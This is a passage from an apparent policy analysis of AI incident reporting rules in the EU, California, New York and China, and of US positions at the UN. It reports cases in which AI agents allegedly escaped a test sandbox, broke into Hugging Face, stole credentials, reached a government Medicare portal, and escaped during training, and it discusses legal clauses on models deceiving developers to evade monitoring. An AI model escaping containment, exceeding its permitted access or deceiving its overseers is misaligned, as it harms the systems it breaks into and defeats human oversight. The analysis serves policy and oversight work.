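Incidents also cross borders more easily than rules do. Even if Australia had had the strictest AI law in the world in June, the agent would still have come from an American company's computers. The Hugging Face case involved an American developer's agents on one side and a Chinese developer's model on the other, and no government directed either. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his decision to sign the Norwegian-Finnish call by saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". Even a government that rejects any foreign say over its own AI companies has reason to want information from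 abroad when a foreign agent turns up in its networks.

A developer that reports an incident can also carry on training its next model the same day, although reporting takes staff time and may be embarrassing. This matters most to the country in the lead. The Straits Times reports that Trump told the General Assembly he would not "stifle growth" in a technology he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. He could accept a warning line without going back on that.

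Cheating also does less harm under a reporting agreement than under a treaty that limits training. If the United States stopped training its largest models under such a treaty while China secretly continued, the United States could lose its lead, perhaps for good. If the United States reported its incidents and China hid some, Washington would have given away some information and received less than it was promised, but it would not have fallen behind in the technology. Rivals that distrust each other can therefore accept a reporting agreement much more easily.

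Recent events fit this argument. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Four months before the deadline, no such agreement existed, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). But the United States and China agreed to a channel within five days of Bessent's announcement. The comparison is a little unfair because a channel is a far smaller commitment than binding limits, but that is also why the two countries could agree to it.

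Reporting has some effect on development. Albanese said that lessons from the Medicare case would inform his government's planned AI standards legislation. Every well-documented incident strengthens the case for regulation, so a government that opposes limits may come to see public reports as a slow route to them. Confidential reports between governments carry less of this risk, but they also do less to inform parliaments and the public.

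### Reasons to hide an incident

A company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Two weeks later Albanese had set up a taskforce, was seeking advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and was considering a referral to the federal police. He said there would "obviously be legal consequences". These are normal responses to an intrusion into a government system, but they could discourage the next company that finds something similar in its logs from reporting it. Spielkamp proposes threatening company heads with prison and their firms with fines in the billions, which could make developers more careful but also less willing to report. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by punishing concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

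Companies have other reasons to keep incidents quiet. A report can worry customers and investors, and it may reveal a weakness before engineers have fixed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents anyway, but how often companies hide them is unknown, because hidden incidents do not appear in any record.

Some incidents go unreported because the developer hasn't noticed them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare activity about two months after it happened, in a review of what its models had been doing, so a duty to report within 24 hours would have made no difference in June or July. For reporting to work, developers have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents.

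A state has stronger reasons for secrecy than a company. If an agent escaped from a military laboratory, reporting the escape would reveal to a rival that the agent existed and what it could do. The affected state may also prefer silence, since admitting an intrusion shows where its defences are weak. Even Albanese, who argued that people had a right to know, said that anything touching on national security would stay confidential. A government might also misuse the system by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident, and the receiving state would find this hard to disprove.

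Whether a state benefits from hiding an incident depends largely on how likely others are to discover it. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing in public about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments, including the Soviet one, had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Radiation can be detected from abroad and traced roughly to its source, but AI incidents vary much more in how easily they can be detected and traced. Hugging Face could count the agents' actions in its own systems, so silence from OpenAI would have hidden the attack's origin but not the attack itself. In such a case a prompt admission benefits the state where the agent came from, because the victim will otherwise look for an enemy to blame.

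When an AI agent breaks its instructions but never leaves the developer's network, there is no outside victim to notice. The developer or its government can keep the incident quiet at little risk, even though the near miss may be the earliest warning of a problem other developers are about to have. Self-interest therefore gives developers and governments the most reason to report an incident after it has reached another country, and the least while others could still prevent the next one.

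## What counts as an AI incident, and who must report one?

As of December 2026, the European Union, California and China all have rules in force that can require a company to report an incident involving AI, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Their definitions of an incident only partly overlap, and their reporting deadlines range from one hour to 15 days.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

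The best-known definitions carry no duty to report. They come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that does not include China. In the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

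- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is an *AI hazard*.

Other writers use "incident" both for events that caused harm and for those that could have. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count all events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents.

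The OECD has since added a common reporting form with 29 criteria, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Governments that adopt it would record the same facts about each case but still decide under their own laws how to respond. The form is of little use unless someone is required to complete it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wants its own guidance to fit the form, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

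### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does create duties. Its term is *serious incident*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the definition beside the reporting rules. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
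- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The threshold is higher than the OECD's because the harm must have occurred and must usually be serious.

Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance*). They have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death and 2 after a disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 but hardly applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed this year, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

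Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Omnibus did not change this timetable, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*.

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta declined to. A cybersecurity breach is not itself one of the outcomes that make an incident serious under the Act, so a company could have a five-day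 deadline for an event that the Act does not clearly oblige it to report.

### California and New York

California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations (100 trillion trillion) to train a model, which only very large training runs reach. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four such incidents:

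- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
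- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer designed a test to provoke the behaviour.

The second clause can cover an event in which nobody is hurt, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Only the clause on deception covers events that cause no harm at all.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost identical to California's, but New York's deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer will have 72 hours to report after it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls this a marked departure from California's law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first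 violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will also start requiring reports at the beginning of 2027, along with independent audits.

California kept its reporting duty when it passed two laws on outside auditors in September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). No federal law specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. Both states would let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal government adopted one at least as strict.

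### China's four-hour rule

China regulates network security much more tightly than AI incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover events that damage networks, systems or data through attacks, software faults, human mistakes or natural disasters. A break-in by an AI agent at a Chinese company would fit this definition, even though the definition doesn't mention AI.

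The regulator sorts incidents into four grades, and operators must report those in the top three. An incident reaches the third grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of at least a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority for their sector. Government bodies have two hours, and most other operators have four hours to tell the regulator's provincial office. All of them can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. A full report is due within 30 days after they have dealt with the incident.

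China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers that find illegal content on their services to remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. That duty would not apply to an agent that escaped from a test but wrote nothing illegal. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not define an AI incident.

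| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes; otherwise it is a "hazard" | Nobody has to report | None | In use, voluntary |
| EU, most capable models | Yes, usually serious harm | Developer to the European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days in the voluntary code | In force |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, usually serious harm | Maker to a national authority | 2–15 days | Mostly postponed |
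| California | Yes, except for deception | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours in imminent danger | In force |
| New York | Yes, except for deception | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours in imminent danger | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity | Yes, graded by size | Network operator to the regulator, police or sector authority | 1–4 hours | In force |

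### Cases on the borderline

If an AI agent reached a dam's control system and an engineer disconnected the agent before it opened a gate, the OECD would call this a hazard. The EU's definition would not cover it because no harm occurred, and California's would cover it only if the agent had deceived its developer in the process.

The rules also differ on misuse. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the OECD counts the event as an incident because its definition covers the use of AI as well as its malfunctions. In the EU it is probably a serious incident. In California the developer does not have to report it, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, nobody stole the model and it did not escape control. The developer would have to report the same death if the model had attacked the hospital against the developer's wishes.

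European data protection law covers accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones, Mondaq notes, and so does NIS2, the EU's law on the security of essential services. British hacking offences, by contrast, require a person with knowledge or intent, and no court has decided how that applies to an agent acting alone. Intent can also decide how one government responds to another. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

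California's reporting form would not help much with that question. It must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers can also say what caused the incident and which countries the agent reached, but neither is required.

Most of these reporting duties don't cover military systems. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California and New York exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and China's Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If an army's AI agent escaped into a civilian network, the victim might have to report the intrusion, but these laws would not require the army to explain it.

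Incidents that stay inside a company, or barely leave it, are the hardest for outsiders to count. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In one of them, on 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Definitions that require death, injury or enormous damage would leave out most events of this kind.

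### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The July attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, is a good case for testing the definitions because both companies have described it in detail. Nobody was hurt, but the agents stole credentials and took over servers, which can reasonably be called harm to property. The attack was therefore an incident under the OECD's definition, though that classification imposed no obligations on anyone.

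Only the deception clause of California's law could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they did so by deception, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This slightly overstates the exclusion, which covers only deception in tests meant to provoke it, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' skill at hacking. The state nevertheless concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

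Bonta's lawsuit rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. In August, the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

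New York's law would have made no difference even if it had been in force, because its definition of an incident leaves out the same events as California's, though its reporting deadline is a fifth as long.

In Europe, it is unclear whether the breach counts as an incident. Mondaq's lawyers think it depends on the consequences, some of which investigators had not yet established when the lawyers wrote. OpenAI could also argue that the breach doesn't count because one of the models was unreleased. If it did count, the voluntary code would have given OpenAI five days to report it. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, within about three days of finding the evidence in its logs, so the code would hardly have sped up disclosure.

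Hugging Face may have had to report the breach as its victim. European data protection law would have required it to report within 72 hours if the breach put personal data at risk, but the company found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests. NIS2 requires the companies it covers to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Neither duty depends on who or what the attacker is. China's rules did not apply because the affected networks were not in China.

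The table counts the day from the moment when the company with the duty discovers the incident.

| Authority | Would a legal duty have informed it within a day? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | The state considers the breach below its threshold |
| New York's new AI office | No | Same definition, and the duty starts in 2027 |
| European AI Office | No | Five days under the code, if the breach counts at all |
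| A European cybersecurity authority | Possibly, through Hugging Face | Only if NIS2 covers the company and the incident was significant |
| Chinese authorities | No | No network in China was involved |
| Other governments | No | No reporting duty applied |

The FBI learned of the intrusion early because Hugging Face reported it without waiting to learn who was behind it. At that point, Hugging Face could say only that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff connected it to their own test on the weekend of 18 July, and the company told Hugging Face on 20 July.

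The shortest reporting deadlines therefore fall on victims, who can describe the damage but often cannot explain it. Developers can explain it but have days or weeks to report, even though a government deciding whether it is under attack needs their explanation most. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, US law is unsettled on whether the company behind an AI system must also notify the authorities of a breach it caused elsewhere. As with the Medicare portal, no deadline could have helped before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done.

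### No duty to warn another government

Of these rules, only the EU's require one government to tell another about an incident, and only within the EU. When a significant incident affects several member states, NIS2 requires the authority that receives the report to inform the other affected states. This works among 27 countries that share laws and a court. The AI Act allows, but does not require, European regulators to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement to protect it.

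When an American developer reports to the European AI Office, the company informs a foreign authority, but the US government does not. The EU would also have to notice if the company never reported.

California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may, at its discretion, share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase a lawyer might stretch to include foreign governments. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, so foreign officials could not obtain them that way. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. Chinese operators report to Chinese authorities, and China's measures do not provide for passing the reports abroad.

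Alliances have not filled the gap. The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the G7, a group of seven large democracies, but companies take part voluntarily and describe how they manage risks, not individual incidents. Government AI safety institutes in several allied countries work together on testing methods. Intelligence agencies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, but outsiders would not see most of these warnings. Australia and the United States both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, yet according to Albanese, Australia first heard about the Medicare portal from OpenAI. That is one case, and an American agency may not have known about it either.

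Washington would have to learn of an incident before it could warn Beijing through the new channel, and neither government has published the channel's threshold. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI spoke to law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but by California's reading, SB 53 did not require it to. Beijing might not learn of an incident either, because China's measures require operators to report damage to their own networks. A Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into an American company would have no clear duty to tell the Chinese government.

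## What exactly does the United States reject, and how do others answer?

Governments would have to agree to any duty to warn one another of AI incidents, and the United States has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. How much that rejection rules out depends on what the United States is refusing.

A state can reject a *global regulator*, a body above governments with the power to license, inspect or forbid. It can reject *common standards*, which are agreed methods of building or testing a technology. It can also reject a *common regulatory vocabulary*, shared definitions of terms such as "incident" or "human control" that different states could use in their own rules. A state can reject one of these and accept another. For example, seismologists everywhere use the same magnitude scale for earthquakes, but each country writes its own building code and no world authority inspects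 the buildings.

### What Washington rules out

The US government has rejected a global AI regulator in similar terms for more than a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026 and advised governments against joining international efforts that were either symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In September 2026 he told the Council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, MeriTalk reports. The United States had also declined to sign the declaration of the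 February 2025 Paris AI summit, where Vice President J.D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

The American position on common standards is mixed. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States wanted an AI ecosystem that worked with other countries' technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". In the same speech he announced an initiative to develop "industry-led, open, and secure" standards for AI agents. Washington therefore does not object to standards that companies write and other countries choose to adopt, and it would like American ones to spread. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief* reports an earlier remark by Kratsios that exports of American AI would let the world speak the same language in regulating it. A country that buys American chips, models and applications also adopts many American technical conventions without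 signing an agreement.

In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios attacked bureaucracies, centralised control and "technocrats", but he didn't object to shared definitions. News reports of his September statement to the Council quote no such objection either, and dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he called the United States committed to diplomacy on emerging technology. He didn't endorse common terms, though, and the lack of an objection doesn't mean he supports them.

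On cybersecurity, the United States has accepted a UN forum where governments discuss what states should and shouldn't do with a technology. In its *Explanation of vote* from the General Assembly's 2025 session, it said it was pleased to join the consensus on a resolution about the UN's working group on the security of information technology. It also recognised the significance of the Global Mechanism, the permanent forum that succeeds the group, but insisted that the forum must not add exorbitant costs to the UN budget. It has not shown the same tolerance on AI. An American official who worries about dialogue "drifting" into governance might see a glossary written at the UN as the first step, but might accept the same definitions in an agreement with one other government.

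| What a state can refuse | US position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A global regulator | Rejected | Security Council statements of 2025 and 2026; New Delhi speech |
| Common standards | Accepted if industry leads and adoption is voluntary; rejected if an international body imposes them | New Delhi speech |
| A common vocabulary | Open | No objection in the New Delhi speech, and no endorsement |

### The renaming of AI

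The United States has changed the most basic word in that vocabulary on its own. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). Stan found no official transcript that day, and news outlets' versions of the speech differ in places, including on whether the new name is one word or two.

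Calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" causes trouble because AI researchers already used the new term in a narrower sense, and they now have no separate term for that sense that American officials would recognise. The new name would otherwise do little damage. If it covers exactly what the old one did, translators can swap the two, much as they already translate between English and Chinese.

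In his Council statement, Kratsios quoted Trump in rejecting any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". In the new American sense of "superintelligence", he was refusing international regulation of AI. A reader who doesn't know about the renaming could easily take the word in its older sense and think he was refusing a plan to keep machines much cleverer than people under control, which most governments would want.

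Treaty drafters would have the same problem. If governments banned "superintelligence", meaning hypothetical systems, the ban would also cover a spam filter on an American reading. Drafters could avoid this, and make the name largely irrelevant, by defining the banned systems by what they can do or, as California's law does, by the amount of computing used to train them.

Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, objected in October to the United States renaming AI "Super Intelligence". According to *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he complained that Washington was replacing "generally accepted and clear terminology". He also saw the change as a departure from human control over significant decisions and as part of a strategy to dominate the technology.

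Alimov is right that the old term was generally accepted, but it was less clear than he suggests, because governments have long disagreed about which software counts as AI. His point about human control is weak, because changing a technology's name doesn't change who makes the decisions. In November, Russia itself opposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, although a main purpose of such rules is to keep humans in control.

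### Who should make the rules?

The American argument starts from accountability, since voters can remove a government that regulates badly but not an international agency. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Council, and he urged other governments to do the same for their own people.

US officials also worry about who would influence such an agency. In February 2026 Lauren Lovelace of the US mission to the UN said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", according to AP (2026). This concern is serious because a UN body would include China and Russia, and an authoritarian government could cite safety to justify censorship or surveillance.

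One of Kratsios's own figures makes the accountability argument harder to defend. He said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. These users cannot vote in the elections that decide how Washington regulates the companies. Their governments can regulate how people use a model at home, but not how a laboratory in California trains and tests it, as Australia found in the Medicare case.

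The British government starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that elected governments, not technology companies, must take the fundamental decisions on AI, the Otago Daily Times reports in *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. He then promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during Britain's G20 presidency and offered Britain as an "honest broker". On this view, a government that agrees on rules with others stays accountable because its voters can punish it for what it signs. They can do that only if the government can also leave the agreement, so the British position suits an agreement among states much better than a regulator with its own powers.

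The European Union's 27 member states and directly elected parliament made the AI Act together, which shows that democracies can share regulatory power over AI. But the EU's members also share courts, a budget and a parliament, and the UN has nothing comparable for making rules about companies. Spain, an EU member, still argued for global governance when the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel. Its representative said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

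China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the sovereignty argument against Washington. He told the Council that every country had the right to choose AI products according to its own needs and the market, and he criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides. The Irish Times interpreted this remark as aimed at Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. According to Xinhua, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and wanted developing countries to have a greater say.

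China is behind the United States in AI, so it would gain from rules that gave other countries influence over the leader. The consensus-based framework that Fu wants would also let China block any rule it disliked. Fu praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated and which is based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. That is unlikely to reassure American officials who fear authoritarian influence over AI governance. Still, China's self-interest doesn't make Fu wrong about the interests of smaller countries, many of which voted with China in November.

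### Understanding first

Kratsios told the Council that countries should make their own rules for understanding and using AI, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. This is milder than the argument, often made by opponents of early regulation, that governments cannot govern what they don't understand. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he urged governments to build their own expertise and to cooperate by sharing best practices. In New Delhi he had criticised AI policy that focuses on "speculative risks".

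Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, treated the lack of understanding as a reason to cooperate sooner. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that scientific cooperation could begin while governments still disagreed about governance. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, his proposals included a shared understanding of what AI systems can do, comparable tests and quick reporting of serious incidents across borders. Governments learn from incident reports, and one that hears only about its own cases will learn more slowly.

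In Britain's reply, Ed Miliband told the Council that governments must be able to see and assess what AI companies are doing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Burnham's office went further and said that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. A ministry's engineers, however good, will understand little about a model if its developer decides what they may examine. Britain has better access than most countries because its AI Security Institute already works closely with the United States and the leading laboratories. Kratsios's advice to build national expertise would be much harder to follow in a country with no such access.

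The EU had supported the Scientific Panel for the same reason. When the Assembly created it in August 2025, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the Panel and the Global Dialogue would foster "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States voted against the Panel's members six months later.

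Opposition to the Panel is the least convincing part of the American position. A government that wants knowledge to come before rules had good reason to support a panel that summarises research and may not prescribe policy. Lovelace objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, but the United States could have asked for a better procedure. The British representative did something similar, asking the Panel to publish how it would use evidence and settle disagreements.

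### Is existing law enough?

Trump told the General Assembly that his government would monitor AI and could use existing law enforcement powers when necessary, MeriTalk reports. Kratsios told the Council that the government had worked with frontier laboratories to test new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified which legal tools apply to harmful uses.

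His position allows for some new law. In New Delhi he supported "smart updates to existing frameworks" and a national policy to protect children, intellectual property and workers, and he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses. Sector rules can use the expertise and powers of existing regulators. A medicines regulator, for example, knows far more than a new AI agency would about how a wrong dose harms a patient, and it already has inspectors and the backing of the courts.

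Sector rules work less well for an agent that gets out of a test environment, because it belongs to no sector until it reaches someone's systems. The Hugging Face breach showed that reporting laws can miss such a case, and that hacking laws can be hard to apply when nobody intended the intrusion.

Fu told the Council that regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation had to keep improving as new risks arose from the technology and from how people use it. He also wanted "tech giants" to submit to legal regulation and oversight by the public, dpa-AFX reports. Miliband asked for rigorous testing, but added that countries must strengthen their defences because criminals can misuse even a well-tested model. Balakrishnan proposed limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways for people to step in when a system behaves unexpectedly.

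These proposals identify a gap in existing law, which mostly lacks a rule for systems that cause trouble without anyone intending it, though none of them shows that the law has failed everywhere.

### Would common rules slow the leader?

The argument that matters most to Trump is probably that the country leading in AI would have the most to lose if all states had to obey the same limits. He told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins," in MeriTalk's transcription, apparently meaning that the winner of the AI race wins everything. After the summit with Xi, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," The Irish Times reports.

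Kratsios made a broader claim in New Delhi, that a focus on safety protects established companies from competitors and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a source of abundance that the world had abandoned out of fear. The comparison also supports the case for safety, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to create that fear, and a nuclear industry with fewer accidents might have grown faster.

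Balakrishnan agreed with Washington that a halt was unrealistic. The superpowers are rivals, he said, and companies have huge financial incentives to continue. But he argued that a fast car needs good brakes, and that drivers who cross borders need rules everyone recognises. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* quotes his example of traffic lights, which people understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. Like the UN's climate convention, his proposed "framework convention" would be a broad treaty that sets out principles, creates institutions and leaves the details for later.

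Traffic lights are a good example because they do delay individual drivers. Miliband told the Council that the world did not face a choice between progress and safety, but some safeguards plainly delay companies, such as a requirement to pass an independent test before releasing a model. But a shared definition of an incident would cost a developer almost nothing, and it could save money for a company that now has to check its logs against different definitions in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany.

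Kratsios also said that a lack of trust and regulatory certainty are the main obstacles to AI use in the United States. Common rules could help with both, especially for American companies that want to sell abroad. Foreign customers would have less reason to worry about depending on an American system if they knew its maker had to tell them when it went wrong.

Fu warned that exclusive groupings would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, endangering global security. Such a split would also make governments slower to compare incidents.

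### Two votes at the UN

The United States has twice in 2026 voted against UN texts on AI, in very different company.

On 12 February the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel. It would normally have done so without a vote, but the American representative asked for a recorded one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 117 countries voted in favour, including Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia. The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. She asked the UN to return to its core missions, such as peace and security. Yet when France brought AI to the Security Council in September as a question of peace and security, Kratsios warned against global governance there too. He supported dialogue, though, so the American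 objection seems to concern what the UN may do about AI more than which UN body discusses it.

Ukraine abstained for an unrelated reason. It supported the Panel but objected to one member, a Russian expert on AI regulation whom it accused of close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The second vote took place in late November in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes all member states. The committee approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December.

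72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Russia proposed the draft resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and that Brazil, India and China voted for it. Its 13 points affirm a central role for the UN in discussing AI and support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They also oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and ask for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The draft does not cover military AI.

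No votes rose from two in February to 57 in November, but the 55 additional votes came from governments that had not adopted the American view. Norway voted against the Russian draft two months after its prime minister helped launch the call for control of frontier AI, which asked UN members to explore an international institution for it. The leaders of Canada and Australia had also signed that call, and their governments objected in November, mainly on procedural grounds. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Britain complained that the text lacked consensus.

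The American explanation was also narrower than usual. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. A government could object to a draft on those grounds and still want common rules, although other American statements leave little doubt that Washington opposes a global regulator.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, dismissed the Western explanations as tricks to delay important decisions. He said the real resistance was to sharing technology and helping developing countries, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He may be partly right. Western governments have long been reluctant to promise technology transfers, and a procedural objection lets them politely avoid saying so. But Russia also had something to gain from the vote. It could present itself as a champion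 of poorer countries while giving up little, since the text left out the military uses of AI, on which its ambassador sees no need for further restrictions.

A state votes on a whole text, including its wording, timing and sponsor. It may want common rules and still vote no because the draft is vague, duplicates other work or comes from a government at war with its neighbour. It may also vote yes with reservations, as Mexico did when it asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue.

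Countries can refuse to sign the same text for opposite reasons. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, but Britain complained that the text was not practical enough about global governance, and it now wants a single set of global standards. Similarly, if the United States voted against a UN text on AI incidents, it might still accept the same definition of "incident" in an agreement with Beijing.

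## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

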